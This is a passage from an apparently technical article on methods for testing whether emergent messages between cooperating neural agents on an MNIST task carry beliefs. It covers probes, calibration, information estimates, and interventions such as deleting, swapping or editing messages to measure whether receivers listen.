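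Each message needs two such references, one computed from its sender's pixels alone and one from the whole team's. The sender's proper belief lies somewhere between them, because the messages it received may have passed on only part of what its teammates saw. Mousavi and colleagues already built most of the second reference when they gave all the agents' patches to one central network, although they used it as a competing method and not as a reference for belief. Messages arrive one step late, so in a team of two, the second reference for a sender that has seen five patches should include those five and only the first four of its partner's.

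The first reference is cleaner when agents move randomly. Agents that have learned where to look may choose their route partly based on what a teammate told them, so the places an agent has visited can carry information about its teammate's patches.

### Probing for the whole distribution

The next step is to train a probe that takes a message and outputs ten probabilities. The simplest version multiplies the message by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies softmax. If $b(k)$ is the target belief in digit $k$ and $\hat b_k(m)$ is the probe's output for message $m$, training minimizes the average of

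$$L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} b(k)\,\log_2 \hat b_k(m)$$

This penalty cannot fall below the average entropy of the target beliefs. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and output.

A probe that predicts only the most likely digit would miss most of the belief content. For the sender that gives 60% to a 4, 35% to a 9 and 5% to the rest, a probe that outputs 98% for 4 and 1% for 9 has the right top label, but its divergence from the sender's belief is about 1.5 bits.

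A useful baseline is a second probe that receives only the sender's top digit. Its best possible output is the average belief of all senders that favour that digit. If the messages contain only best guesses, the message probe will do no better. In the parcel example, both probes would then miss the sender's belief by 0.18 bits on average, whereas a probe reading full beliefs would have no error. The comparison should focus on undecided senders, for example those whose top digit has a probability below 90%, because late in an episode most senders are nearly certain and any reasonable probe does well on them.

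The target can be either the reference belief or the sender's own prediction. If messages match the sender's prediction more closely than they match the reference belief, they carry the network's estimate, whether or not the evidence supports it.

Work on game-playing networks shows that beliefs are harder to find than facts. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on over two million simulated hands of six-player poker and probed its internal activations. A probe with one hidden layer identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time. They also probed for equity, the player's chance of winning as estimated by simulation, but the probe's output had a correlation of only 0.59 with the target, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

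Hand rank follows from cards the model has been shown, so reading it from the activations does not demonstrate a belief about anything hidden. Equity depends on hidden cards, but it is a single number, and many different beliefs about the opponents' cards give the same chance of winning. The equity result is therefore evidence that the model tracks something related to a belief, but only weak evidence that it tracks the full probability distribution over those cards.

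### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. To check this for the digit agents, the researcher groups their predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. With 100 predictions in a bin, a share near 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

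The result depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Suppose a sender always gives its top prediction 99% but is right only 80% of the time. A probe trained on the true digits will learn to answer 80% and will look perfectly calibrated, even though the sender is badly overconfident. A probe trained to reproduce the sender's predictions would answer 99%, and comparing that with the true digits would reveal the overconfidence.

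Double counting and the plain-distance reward can both cause overconfidence. To tell them apart, the researcher should also plot calibration at each time step, both for the communicating team and for a team trained without a channel. If overconfidence grows over time only in the communicating team, that suggests double counting.

### What the message adds to the latest patch and position

A message can predict a belief well simply because it describes what the sender is looking at. To find out whether it does more, the researcher trains one probe on the sender's latest patch $o$ and position $p$, and another on the same inputs plus the message. The gain is

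$$G = L(o, p) - L(o, p, m)$$

where each $L$ is the average penalty on images that neither probe trained on. This estimates $I(M; b \mid o, p)$, the information about the belief that the message adds. The first probe must be a good one, such as a small convolutional network. If it reads patches poorly, the message will appear to add information that the patch already contained.

This comparison would have been decisive for the predator–prey agents in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. The paper measured positive signalling by training a classifier to predict a sender's action from its message, and the classifier generally did better when messages could hold more information. But each message depends only on the sender's current observation, so a good probe given that observation would gain nothing from the message. Some link between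 message and action is also built in, because the sender's policy receives the raw scores from which the message is computed.

A positive gain rules out messages that describe only the latest patch, but not messages that repeat an earlier one. An experiment in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) shows why this matters. Wu and Xiao were looking for messages in which agents refer to themselves. They gave each of two agents a private state with three possible values and showed it to the agent only at the start of a ten-step episode. At every step, each agent had to act on both its own state and its partner's. In all ten training runs, the messages revealed far more about the sender's own state than about its partner's.

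A linear probe could always read the agent's own state from its memory vector. It read the partner's state correctly 33.4% of the time at the start, which is chance level, and 99.9% of the time two steps later. The agents' memory therefore held the partner's state, but their messages left it out. This is sensible, because the partner already had that information. Since a belief found in a memory vector may be missing from the messages, the probe has to read the messages themselves.

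After the first step, these messages would also pass the test for information beyond the latest observation, because the sender could no longer see its own state. But the sender had seen that state clearly once and was not uncertain about it, so it was sending a remembered observation.

The digit agents' messages might instead contain a compressed picture of everything the sender has seen, from which a probe could compute a belief. To test for this, the researcher can train one network to reconstruct the sender's earlier patches from the belief alone, and another to reconstruct them from the belief and the message. If the second does much better, the messages contain details of the image as well as, or instead of, a belief. Wu and Xiao similarly require that, given the sender's state, a message reveal almost nothing about the sender's other private information.

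Their finding is also a reason to test whose evidence a digit message contains. The researcher can compute one reference belief from the sender's patches and another from its partner's, then fit the logarithms of the probe's output as a weighted sum of the logarithms of these two beliefs. A weight near zero on the partner's belief would mean that senders leave out evidence received from their partners, which is one way to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

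### Messages about misread digits

A probe can also test whether messages about misread digits resemble messages about the true digit or the predicted one. The researcher first trains the probe only on messages whose senders predicted the right digit. The true and predicted digits are the same for these messages, so the training cannot favor either. The researcher then applies the probe to messages from senders that were wrong. If a sender mistook a 9 for a 4 and its message carries that belief, the probe should output "4".

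This test works best in the hardest settings, where there are more errors to examine. A team with 97.75% accuracy makes 225 errors on the 10,000 test images, while a team with 88% accuracy makes 1,200. Single agents predicting in the middle of an episode will usually make more errors than their team.

Some 9s look like 4s, however, and a message that contained only a picture of the strokes would then look like a message about a 4 as well. The reference classifier helps here, because it shows what a good reader would have concluded from the same pixels. Suppose the digit is a 9 and the sender predicts a 4:

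| | Probe answers 4 | Probe answers 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference also favours 4 | The message fits either the sender's belief or a picture of misleading strokes | The message contains evidence that neither the sender's prediction nor the reference uses |
| Reference favours 9 | The message follows the sender's own mistake | The message contains good evidence that the sender's prediction does not use |

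The lower left cell is the best evidence for a belief, but it is not conclusive, because a sender that misperceived one stroke might pass on its misperception and let the other agents draw the conclusion. The reference in this test should include the teammates' pixels, because otherwise a sender misled by a teammate's message would appear to have made its own mistake.

### Controls for probes

All messages from an image must be in either the probe's training data or its test data, not both, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing images from its training data. One sound approach is to fit the probe on messages from half of the 10,000 test images and test it on messages from the other half.

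To check for leaks between the training and test halves, the researcher shuffles the labels by giving each image the label of another, keeps each image's messages together, and repeats the whole procedure. If the probe still beats chance on the test half, there is a leak.

A probe's score should also be compared with the right baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. Wu and Xiao trained a probe to detect whether noise would corrupt the message an agent was about to send, which the agent could not know. The probe was right 70% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 75% of the time, because 75% of messages were not corrupted. The probe had fitted noise in its training data. Most poker hands are weak, so Kamel and colleagues limited the number of examples of the common ranks. The digits in MNIST are roughly balanced, but the senders' confidence is not, so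 a test of confidence should include similar numbers of sure and unsure senders.

What a probe's success shows depends on how powerful the probe is. For twelve-number messages, a linear probe has 130 adjustable parameters, and one with a hidden layer of 64 units has 1,482. In the poker study, a linear probe identified about 80% of hand ranks, and a probe with a hidden layer identified 98%. A powerful probe's success shows that the message contains the information in some form, but the probe may be inferring the conclusion from evidence in the message. A linear probe can do little of that inference, so its success suggests that the sender had already drawn the conclusion.

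The receiver is a natural standard for the probe's capacity. A digit agent decodes each message with a single layer of 64 units, so a probe with one hidden layer of that size is about as powerful as the first stage of a real receiver. Reporting results from both probes is better than choosing one. The researcher should also run both on messages from untrained message heads, as with the maps.

### The bias in estimates of information

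Mutual information looks like a way to avoid choosing a probe, but estimating it from a limited sample has its own difficulty. The direct method counts how often each message occurs with each digit and puts these frequencies into the formula. Chance makes the frequencies uneven even when messages and digits are unrelated, so the estimate is too high on average. With $A$ possible messages, $K$ digits and $n$ samples, the excess is roughly

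$$\frac{(A-1)(K-1)}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

For 16 symbols, ten digits and 1,000 samples, this is about 0.1 bits, which is tolerable. The method fails for real-valued vectors. If no message repeats, each one occurs with exactly one digit, so the estimate is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, the maximum, even for random numbers. Rounding does not help much, because even reducing each of the twelve numbers to "high" or "low" gives 4,096 possible messages, far too many for 1,000 samples.

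Probes provide a safer figure. If a probe trained on the true digits has an average penalty of $L$ bits on new images, then, apart from sampling error,

$$I(M; S) \ge H(S) - L$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the digit before the message. A penalty of 0.5 bits would mean that the messages contain at least 2.82 bits about the digit. A weak probe makes this figure too low but never too high. Neural estimators like the one Lambrechts and colleagues used for memory vectors can also overfit, so they need new images and a run with shuffled labels too.

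### Rules and behaviour instead of probes

A probe's matrix is hard to read, so some researchers have looked for explicit rules instead. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm for messages made of discrete symbols. It groups the messages by a property of the image, such as shape, and finds the positions at which every message in a group has the same symbol. It records positions that vary together as a combination, and discards positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since these cannot distinguish the groups.

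They applied it to agents that described simple drawings of two shapes in ten-symbol messages. In one set of agents, seven of the ten positions never changed. In the other three positions, the algorithm found rules for certain shapes and for whether both shapes were filled, but none for how the shapes were placed relative to each other. A designer could learn from this that the agents had probably failed to communicate one of the three properties that define each drawing. On photographs, the agents picked the right image about 95% of the time, but the rules were much less informative. In one case, eight symbols together stood for "skateboarding", and no part of the message had a meaning of its own.

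ASRD finds only rules that have no exceptions, although the researchers removed rare messages before running it. A symbol that appeared in 90% of messages about circles and 10% of the others would carry a good deal of information but produce no rule. ASRD is therefore badly suited to measuring degrees of confidence. When few images share a property, their messages may also agree at some position by chance, so the shuffled control is as necessary here as it is for a probe. To use ASRD on the digit agents, a researcher would first have to sort their real-valued messages into discrete groups. The researcher could then look for rules about the sender's predicted digit and confidence as well as the true digit.

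All these methods require a record of what the agents saw. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, consider an observer who has only the messages and the actions that followed. A speaker knows which square of a five-by-five grid is the goal, and a listener has to go there. If the listener always takes a shortest path and goes right, right and up, the goal cannot be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. The observer can narrow down the goal by combining many episodes with the same message.

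Their program learns to do this by guessing the starting state, simulating an ideal listener from that state, and adjusting the guess until the simulated actions match the real ones. It identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, was one step off for another 12, and was two steps off for the last one.

This is encouraging for monitoring agents from outside, but the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers assigned one fixed message to each goal, so the agents had not learned the code, and the speaker was never uncertain. The listener's actions came from the same trained policy that the program used for its simulations. With uncertain agents, the program would tend to recover what an agent took to be true, because an agent acting sensibly on a false belief behaves like a well-informed agent in a world where that belief is true. It would not recover how sure the agent was.

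### Agents that agree about the wrong thing

Agents can communicate almost perfectly with a code that has little to do with an analyst's labels. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) showed this with the game mentioned earlier, in which a sender tells a receiver which of two photographs of different objects is the target. The sender could choose from 100 symbols. The photographs covered 463 concepts, and a network already trained to recognize objects turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers before the agents saw it. In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, which should have forced the agents to communicate about the concepts, such as beaver or bayonet, rather than visual details like shade and texture.

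The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare how the agents represented the photographs internally. For each agent, they calculated how similar its vectors were for every pair of photographs. They computed the rank correlation between the two agents' lists of similarities. A score of 1 means that both agents' vectors rank the pairs in the same order of similarity. The method can compare vectors of different lengths, so they also compared each agent's vectors with the input. They trained each version 100 times and counted a run as successful if the agents were right at least 80% of the time.

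| Version and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the first version, successful agents agreed with each other almost perfectly but only weakly with the input. The few pairs that failed stayed closer to the input. Photographs of the same concept became less alike to the agents. They should have become more alike if the agents had simply stopped distinguishing between members of a category because they never had to tell one dog from another. Two avocados with a similarity of 0.82 in the input had a similarity of −0.27 for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

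When tested on random noise, agents trained on the same photographs succeeded 95% of the time and those trained on different photographs 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers swapped which of two noise vectors was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases, so a symbol apparently described the target relative to the other vector, somewhat as "the darker one" would.

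The noise result is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that used a feature measuring how dog-like a photograph was could still tell two noise vectors apart. The two vectors would almost never get the same score, although neither contains a dog. The changes in similarity are better evidence, because agents that used concepts should not have pushed the two avocados apart.

The high similarity between these agents could easily be mistaken for evidence that they shared ideas about objects. Similarity between the digit agents would follow from their design, because they run the same network and would represent the same patches, positions and messages identically.

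It is more useful to compare the full message vectors with reference beliefs. The researcher measures the distance between each pair of messages and the difference between the corresponding beliefs, then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of values. Ten tight clusters would produce a high correlation on their own, so the researcher should repeat the calculation using only pairs of senders that favour the same digit. A correlation among those pairs would mean that senders with similar degrees of doubt send similar messages.

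### What later work did about it

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) found the same drift away from the input with a newer vision network. It also lists many papers on such games published after 2018 that did not check for this drift, although a few had adopted the noise test. Adding a training penalty whenever the agents' representations diverged from the input or from each other stopped the drift and left the success rate about the same. The agents still did better than chance on noise, as one would expect if success on noise does not require a meaningless code. The penalty also did not improve their performance on pairs of photographs that differ mainly in how the same things are related.

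The study also casts doubt on topographic similarity, which researchers often treat as a sign of a structured language. This score measures whether similar inputs lead to similar messages. Without the penalty, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the two agents, so a high score may partly reflect how well the agents have adapted to each other.

Another option is to change the game. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, point out that agents can solve such games with something like a hash code, a short fingerprint computed from the pixels. This works less well when the sender and receiver see differently cropped, rotated and coloured versions of an image. With these changes, agents whose vision networks were trained from scratch captured about as much information about objects as agents with a pretrained network. Giving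 the agents a second task, guessing how far an image had been rotated, also helped.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain mathematically why the choice of game matters. If the receiver has to pick the target from two randomly chosen candidates and can learn any rule, the best codes are those that minimize

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

where $P(m)$ is how often the sender uses message $m$. The formula depends only on these frequencies and not on which images share a message. With two symbols, a sender could assign one to each image by tossing a coin once and for all. A receiver that had memorized the list would be right 75% of the time, exactly as if the symbols divided the images evenly into two meaningful classes. If the receiver instead has to reconstruct the image, the best codes give the same message to similar images, provided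 that the sender is able to learn at least one code of this kind.

They tested this on MNIST with messages of four symbols. To measure how well messages revealed the digit, they calculated purity, the share of images whose digit is the most common one for their message. Purity is high by chance when few images share each message, so they compared it with a control that kept the number of images per message but assigned the images at random. Agents trained to pick out the target found it among 41 candidates 79% of the time, but their messages had much lower purity than those of agents trained to reconstruct the target.

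The 2019 digit agents are in a better position than Bouchacourt and Baroni's because their reward depends on the digit itself. Ben Zion and colleagues show that in a variant of the game where the receiver must find another image with the same label, the best codes contain as much information about the label as possible. But the agents trained to reconstruct images never received labels, and their messages still identified the digit almost perfectly. So a message that only describes a picture can still reveal the digit very well.

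## Testing whether receivers use what the messages say

An agent may ignore a message even if a probe can accurately read a belief from it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates positive signalling from positive listening. An agent signals if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It listens if it behaves differently when someone changes the messages it receives. Maps, probes and estimates of mutual information can only establish signalling, which does not imply listening. Lowe and colleagues trained agents that sent informative messages no agent used, even though training seems to give agents no reason to send them.

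### Informative messages that nobody used

Their agents played matrix games in pairs. In the smallest version, each agent chose one of two actions, and a table for each agent gave its reward for every combination of actions. Both agents saw both tables, and their interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, each agent sent the other one of four symbols, with no deduction from its reward. When the tables stayed the same every round, the agents learned to play without communicating. The researchers then drew new rewards at random for each round, which made it harder for each agent to predict what the other would do.

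They measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The maximum score for two actions is 0.693, using natural logarithms. The agents scored about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random symbols, and in one pair the second agent clearly signalled which action it was about to take. From these results alone, an analyst would have concluded that the agents were telling each other their plans.

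Lowe and colleagues also trained agents under three altered conditions. In one, a random symbol replaced every message before the agents saw it, so no message could influence them. In another, the layer that produces messages kept its random initial weights. In the third, messages came from a separate network that shared no parameters with the network choosing actions.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Average reward, 2 actions |
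|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message head | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The messages were just as informative when receivers couldn't read them, so they can't have become informative because they were useful. Rewards also hardly differed whether or not receivers could read the messages.

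This happened because actions and messages shared hidden layers. The layer that chooses actions can only divide the last hidden layer's outputs with straight boundaries, so training has to place situations that call for different actions on different sides. The message head receives the same outputs and also divides them with straight boundaries, so even with random weights it tends to give different symbols to different actions. Most of the association disappeared when actions and messages had separate networks.

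This explanation applies to any message that a network computes from a classifier's memory, including the digit agents' messages. If every receiver ignored its messages from the start, no error would flow back to the message head, so its weights would stay random. The messages would probably still cluster by digit.

The digit agents have a better reason to listen than the agents in the matrix games, because each digit agent sees patches that its partner may never see. In a matrix game, both players see all the payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained networks to predict an opponent's action, the networks did about as well without the opponent's message as with it.

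### Measuring a message's effect

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). The researcher holds everything else in a game fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records the probabilities of its actions. The procedure for one game is:

1. For each message $m$, find the probability $p(m)$ that the sender would send it in this game.
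2. Feed $m$ to the receiver and record the probability $p(a \mid m)$ of each action.
3. Average over messages to get $p(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(a \mid m)$.
4. Compute the mutual information between message and action:

$$CIC = \sum_m \sum_a p(m)\,p(a \mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}$$

The final figure is the average over many games. If the message makes no difference to the receiver, $p(a \mid m)$ equals $p(a)$ and the sum is zero. The published figures have a higher minimum, which for the smallest games is 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages (four). They seem to include a constant, so only the excess over the minimum is informative. The average excess was 0.022, and in 89.3% of the games the figure was within 2% of the minimum, meaning that changing the message had almost no effect. The share of games within 2% was 97.9% with four actions and 99.9% with eight.

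Computing the sum separately for each game is important because a measure that pools games can miss listening entirely. Lowe and colleagues show this for an older measure, instantaneous coordination, which takes the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action across all games. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always gives the best response. Because the payoffs are random, the best response to "I will play 1" is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2. Averaged over games, the receiver's actions look unrelated to the messages, even though the receiver uses every message.

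CIC needs two changes before it will work for the digit agents. A digit agent's history completely determines its message, so only one message has any weight in the sum, and CIC would be zero even for an attentive receiver. The researcher can instead take $K$ messages from other episodes and give them equal weight. The second change concerns what to measure. If a receiver is at 16 to 1 for room B and learns of evidence worth 4 to 1 for room A, it still opens B, although its confidence should fall from 94% to 80%. Probabilities show this effect and choices do not. If $p_k$ is the receiver's distribution over digits after message $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, the effect is

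$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_k \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The full effect of a message may also take several steps to appear, so the researcher should measure it both immediately and at the end of the episode.

Messages can clearly affect a receiver's behaviour even if it ignores their content. Lowe and colleagues count an agent as listening if any message leads to different behaviour from a list of zeros. A receiver that treats all real messages alike but behaves differently when there is none would pass this test. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) set a higher standard, called positive listening with sensitivity, by counting how many alternative messages would have changed what the receiver did.

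### Deleting messages

The result of an intervention depends on what replaces the original message. These replacements are in order of how much they can show:

| Replacement | What a change in the receiver shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The receiver depends on its message input | Whether it needs the content or just handles unfamiliar input badly |
| Random numbers | The receiver reacts to the numbers | The same, since random numbers are also unfamiliar |
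| A message from another episode | The receiver uses content specific to the episode | Whether that content is an observation, a belief or an instruction |
| A message that differs only in the sender's belief | The receiver uses more than the sender's latest observation | Whether the message states the belief or lists the evidence for it |

Deleting messages is the easiest test, but also the most misleading. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its inputs change in a way that never occurred in training, even if the deleted messages contained nothing useful. The digit agents receive zeros in the first step of every episode but rarely after that, so a receiver that gets zeros in the sixth step is in an unfamiliar situation.

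An experiment with language models shows how large this error can be. Language-model agents have begun to send each other internal vectors instead of text. Liu (2026) reviews eighteen such systems in *Beyond Tokens* and notes that people cannot read what the agents send. In one of these systems, the sender transmits its key-value cache, the internal vectors that a language model stores as it processes a text. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this system on medical exam questions in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so the receiver needed a well-formed cache but apparently did not need it to come from the same question.

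Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing the team with another that trained from the start without a channel. That team has learned to manage without messages, so unfamiliar input can't explain any difference between the two. Mousavi and colleagues found that two digit agents made fewer errors with messages than without. This is good evidence of listening if they trained the silent agents without a channel, and weaker evidence if they only cut the channel after training.

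### Replacing messages with noise

Random numbers can match the mean and variance of real messages, which makes them a little more realistic than zeros. But if real messages form ten clusters, most random ones will fall in the empty space between the clusters.

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* provides evidence from trained agents in the nine-agent version of the digit task. Each agent receives messages from eight others, and the researchers replaced some of these with random numbers between −3 and 3. The agents tolerated a few random messages fairly well, but their performance fell considerably when six of the eight were random. One would expect this if receivers average their messages, since three quarters of the average is still genuine with two random messages but only a quarter is with six.

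The researchers also trained an attacker to compose misleading messages within the same range. These did much more damage than random ones, so the receivers are clearly sensitive to the values in a message. But an attacker can usually find inputs that mislead a neural network. The result shows that messages can change the team's answer, though not that ordinary messages normally do so by giving the receivers useful information.

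The same researchers tested a defence whose results suggest that the team may need its messages very little. The defence trains each agent to work with two randomly chosen messages, then takes a vote over many such pairs. It performed well even when six of the eight messages were random. In that case, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no genuine message, and only one contains two. The agents probably relied mostly on their own patches and on averaging their scores. Nine agents with 5×5 patches see up to 1,125 pixels over five steps, counting repeats, which is more than the image contains.

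### Swapping in a message from another episode

Swapping real messages among episodes avoids the problem of unfamiliar messages. The receivers get the same collection of messages as before, but each one comes from the wrong episode. If performance drops, the receivers must have been using something specific to the episode.

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) ran this test on language models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Each science question had eight possible answers and depended on two facts. Each of two agents got one of these facts, along with some irrelevant ones. The sender compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers, and the researchers scored only the receiver's answer.

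| Message | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the same question | 80.8% |
| None | 72.6% |
| From another question | 46.8% |

The receiver did far worse with the wrong message than with no message, so it must have been using the content. Having no message was a normal condition for the receiver, because it was then just the original language model, which the researchers had left unchanged. The benefit of communicating is the 8.2-point gain over no message, while the 34-point gap between right and wrong messages measures how much the receiver relies on the message.

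These results do not show that the messages carried beliefs. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the channel with supervision, and for these questions they used an additional classifier to encourage each message to preserve the correct answer, so a message may have amounted to a suggested answer. They also took each wrong message from a question with a different answer, which makes a misleading suggestion as harmful as possible. The agents did not develop the code by themselves, so this is not a case of emergent communication, though the experiment is a model for how to test it.

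Swapping messages is uninformative if the receiver can do the task without them. Cheng and colleagues gave a sender four invented facts, each pairing two nonsense words, and asked the receiver about one of them. With the right cache, the receiver in their main experiment answered every question correctly. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four options. With a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache. On ordinary benchmark questions, which the same receiver could often solve unaided, it scored at most 2.8 points higher with the right cache than with the wrong one. Swap tests on the digit agents should therefore use small patches and short episodes, and include receivers that have seen mostly blank paper.

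A small overall effect can also be the sum of two large, opposing ones. In Zhang and Emu (2026), *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, opening the channel lowered one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems by only 1.00 point. A message from another problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17. Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one that the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. The receiver did no worse with its own messages on those problems, so the right content was useful but did not have to come from another agent. A similar test for digit agents would feed an agent its own messages. If these help as much as its partner's, the agent may be using the channel as extra memory.

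When swapping digit messages, the researcher should take the replacement from the same time step and from a sender in the same position, since messages may depend on both. Successive messages probably repeat much of their content, so replacing a whole sequence gives a clearer result than replacing a single message. The researcher should measure the receiver's own final scores, because the team's average also includes the sender's. Replaying the receiver's original moves isolates the messages' effect on how it reads its patches, while letting it move freely also captures their effect on where it looks.

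Comparing two kinds of replacement message, one from a different image of the same digit and one from an image of another digit, also helps show what receivers use. If same-digit replacements don't hurt performance but other-digit replacements hurt it a lot, receivers use information about the digit. If same-digit replacements already cause most of the drop in performance, receivers depend on details of the particular image, such as the slant of the writing or which strokes the sender has found.

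### Changing only the sender's belief

A message about another digit differs from the original in the sender's belief, but also in the sender's observations and probably its next move. A test of whether the receiver responds to the belief should therefore use two messages that differ in as little else as possible.

Suppose the sender in the parcel example takes three readings. If they are A, A and A, its odds on A are 64 to 1. If they are B, A and A, in that order, its odds are 4 to 1. Its latest reading and its best guess are A in both cases, so a code that conveys only one of these gives the receiver the same message. If the message conveys the strength of the evidence, the receiver's odds should end up 16 times higher in the first case. A message listing all three readings would also pass this test, and no test of the receiver's behaviour can rule out such a message, because a good receiver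 would reach the same belief from the list.

For the digit agents, the researcher runs the same frozen sender twice. Both runs end with the same patch in the same place, but the earlier patches make the sender confident in one run and unsure in the other. The receiver then gets the message from each run in turn. Gazzaev and colleagues ran a similar test in a task where agents had to follow a chain of facts, changing only one of the sender's facts. The receiver's answer changed 89.4% of the time and became the answer implied by the new fact 72.9% of the time. The sender's facts were certain, however, so this experiment could not test whether a receiver responds to the sender's confidence.

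A quicker method is to edit the twelve numbers directly, for example by moving a message in the direction that a probe associates with greater confidence. This is risky because the result can be unlike any natural message. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common editing methods produce such unnatural vectors. Suppose that all natural messages about a 4 lie within a circle of radius $r$, with one at the right edge, at $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another at the top, at $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the one at the right edge with the second coordinate of the one at the top gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

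An unnatural vector is harmless if whatever makes it unnatural has no effect on the next layer. That is unlikely here, because the weights that expand twelve numbers into 64 will generally pass on every change. At worst, the edit activates normally inactive parts of the network, which can still produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see. Messages from a second run of the sender are safer, provided its patches form plausible handwriting.

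### Displaying the receiver's belief

Researchers can inspect how some receivers interpret a message. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020) describes one such receiver, built for a game in which a speaker sees a whole map and a listener sees only the squares next to its own position. A flag lies at the end of one of two corridors, and the listener has time to explore only one.

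In most systems, the message goes straight into the network that chooses actions. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky worried that such messages would become mere commands, so their listener first combines the message with its current view to predict what it will see later in the episode. The prediction is stored as a list of numbers, which the listener uses along with its current view to choose actions. Another part of the network, trained to turn such lists into images, can convert the prediction into an image of what the listener expects to see.

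After a message, the drawings showed a blurred version of the corridor that leads to success. The listener found the flag more than half the time, which it could not have done by guessing, and its CIC rose during training. This shows that the listener used the messages, and the drawings give a rough idea of what it took from each one.

But the drawings do not show whether the messages are reports or commands, because what the listener will see depends on where it goes. If a message meant "go left", the listener would go left, so a good prediction would be an image of the left corridor. A message that meant "the flag is on the left" would produce the same image. To tell the two meanings apart, the researcher could force the listener down the other corridor after the message and check whether it expects to find no flag there.

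The digit agents need no new network for this, because a researcher can apply their existing prediction layers to a receiver's memory, once with the real message and once with a replacement, and compare the ten probabilities. These probabilities show the receiver's belief about the digit itself, which avoids the ambiguity of predicting future views.

### A relay test for shared belief

A receiver can respond to a message without coming to share the sender's belief. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes agents that learn to coordinate without interpreting signals the same way. If agents pool their beliefs, evidence that agent A gathers should affect what agent B later tells others. One can test this by altering what A saw and measuring how much B's messages change.

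In the parcel example, Bayes' rule predicts the exact shift. Suppose A's only reading changes from "room A" to "room B". A's odds go from 4 to 1 for room A to 4 to 1 against it, a change by a factor of 16, or 2.77 in natural log-odds. If B has one reading for room A, its belief should fall from 94% to 50%. If it has two, its belief should fall from about 98% to 80%. The change in log-odds is 2.77 in both cases, so log-odds are the right scale for the test. The result is a ratio:

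$$R = \frac{\text{change in the log-odds that B's message conveys}}{\text{change that Bayes' rule predicts}}$$

A ratio of 1 means B gave A's evidence its full weight. If B averaged the two agents' log-odds instead of adding them, the ratio would be 0.5. If the agents exchanged and multiplied their beliefs twice, counting the same evidence again, the ratio would be 2. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compares people with Bayes' rule in a similar way, treating shifts that are too small as conservatism and shifts that are too large as over-reaction.

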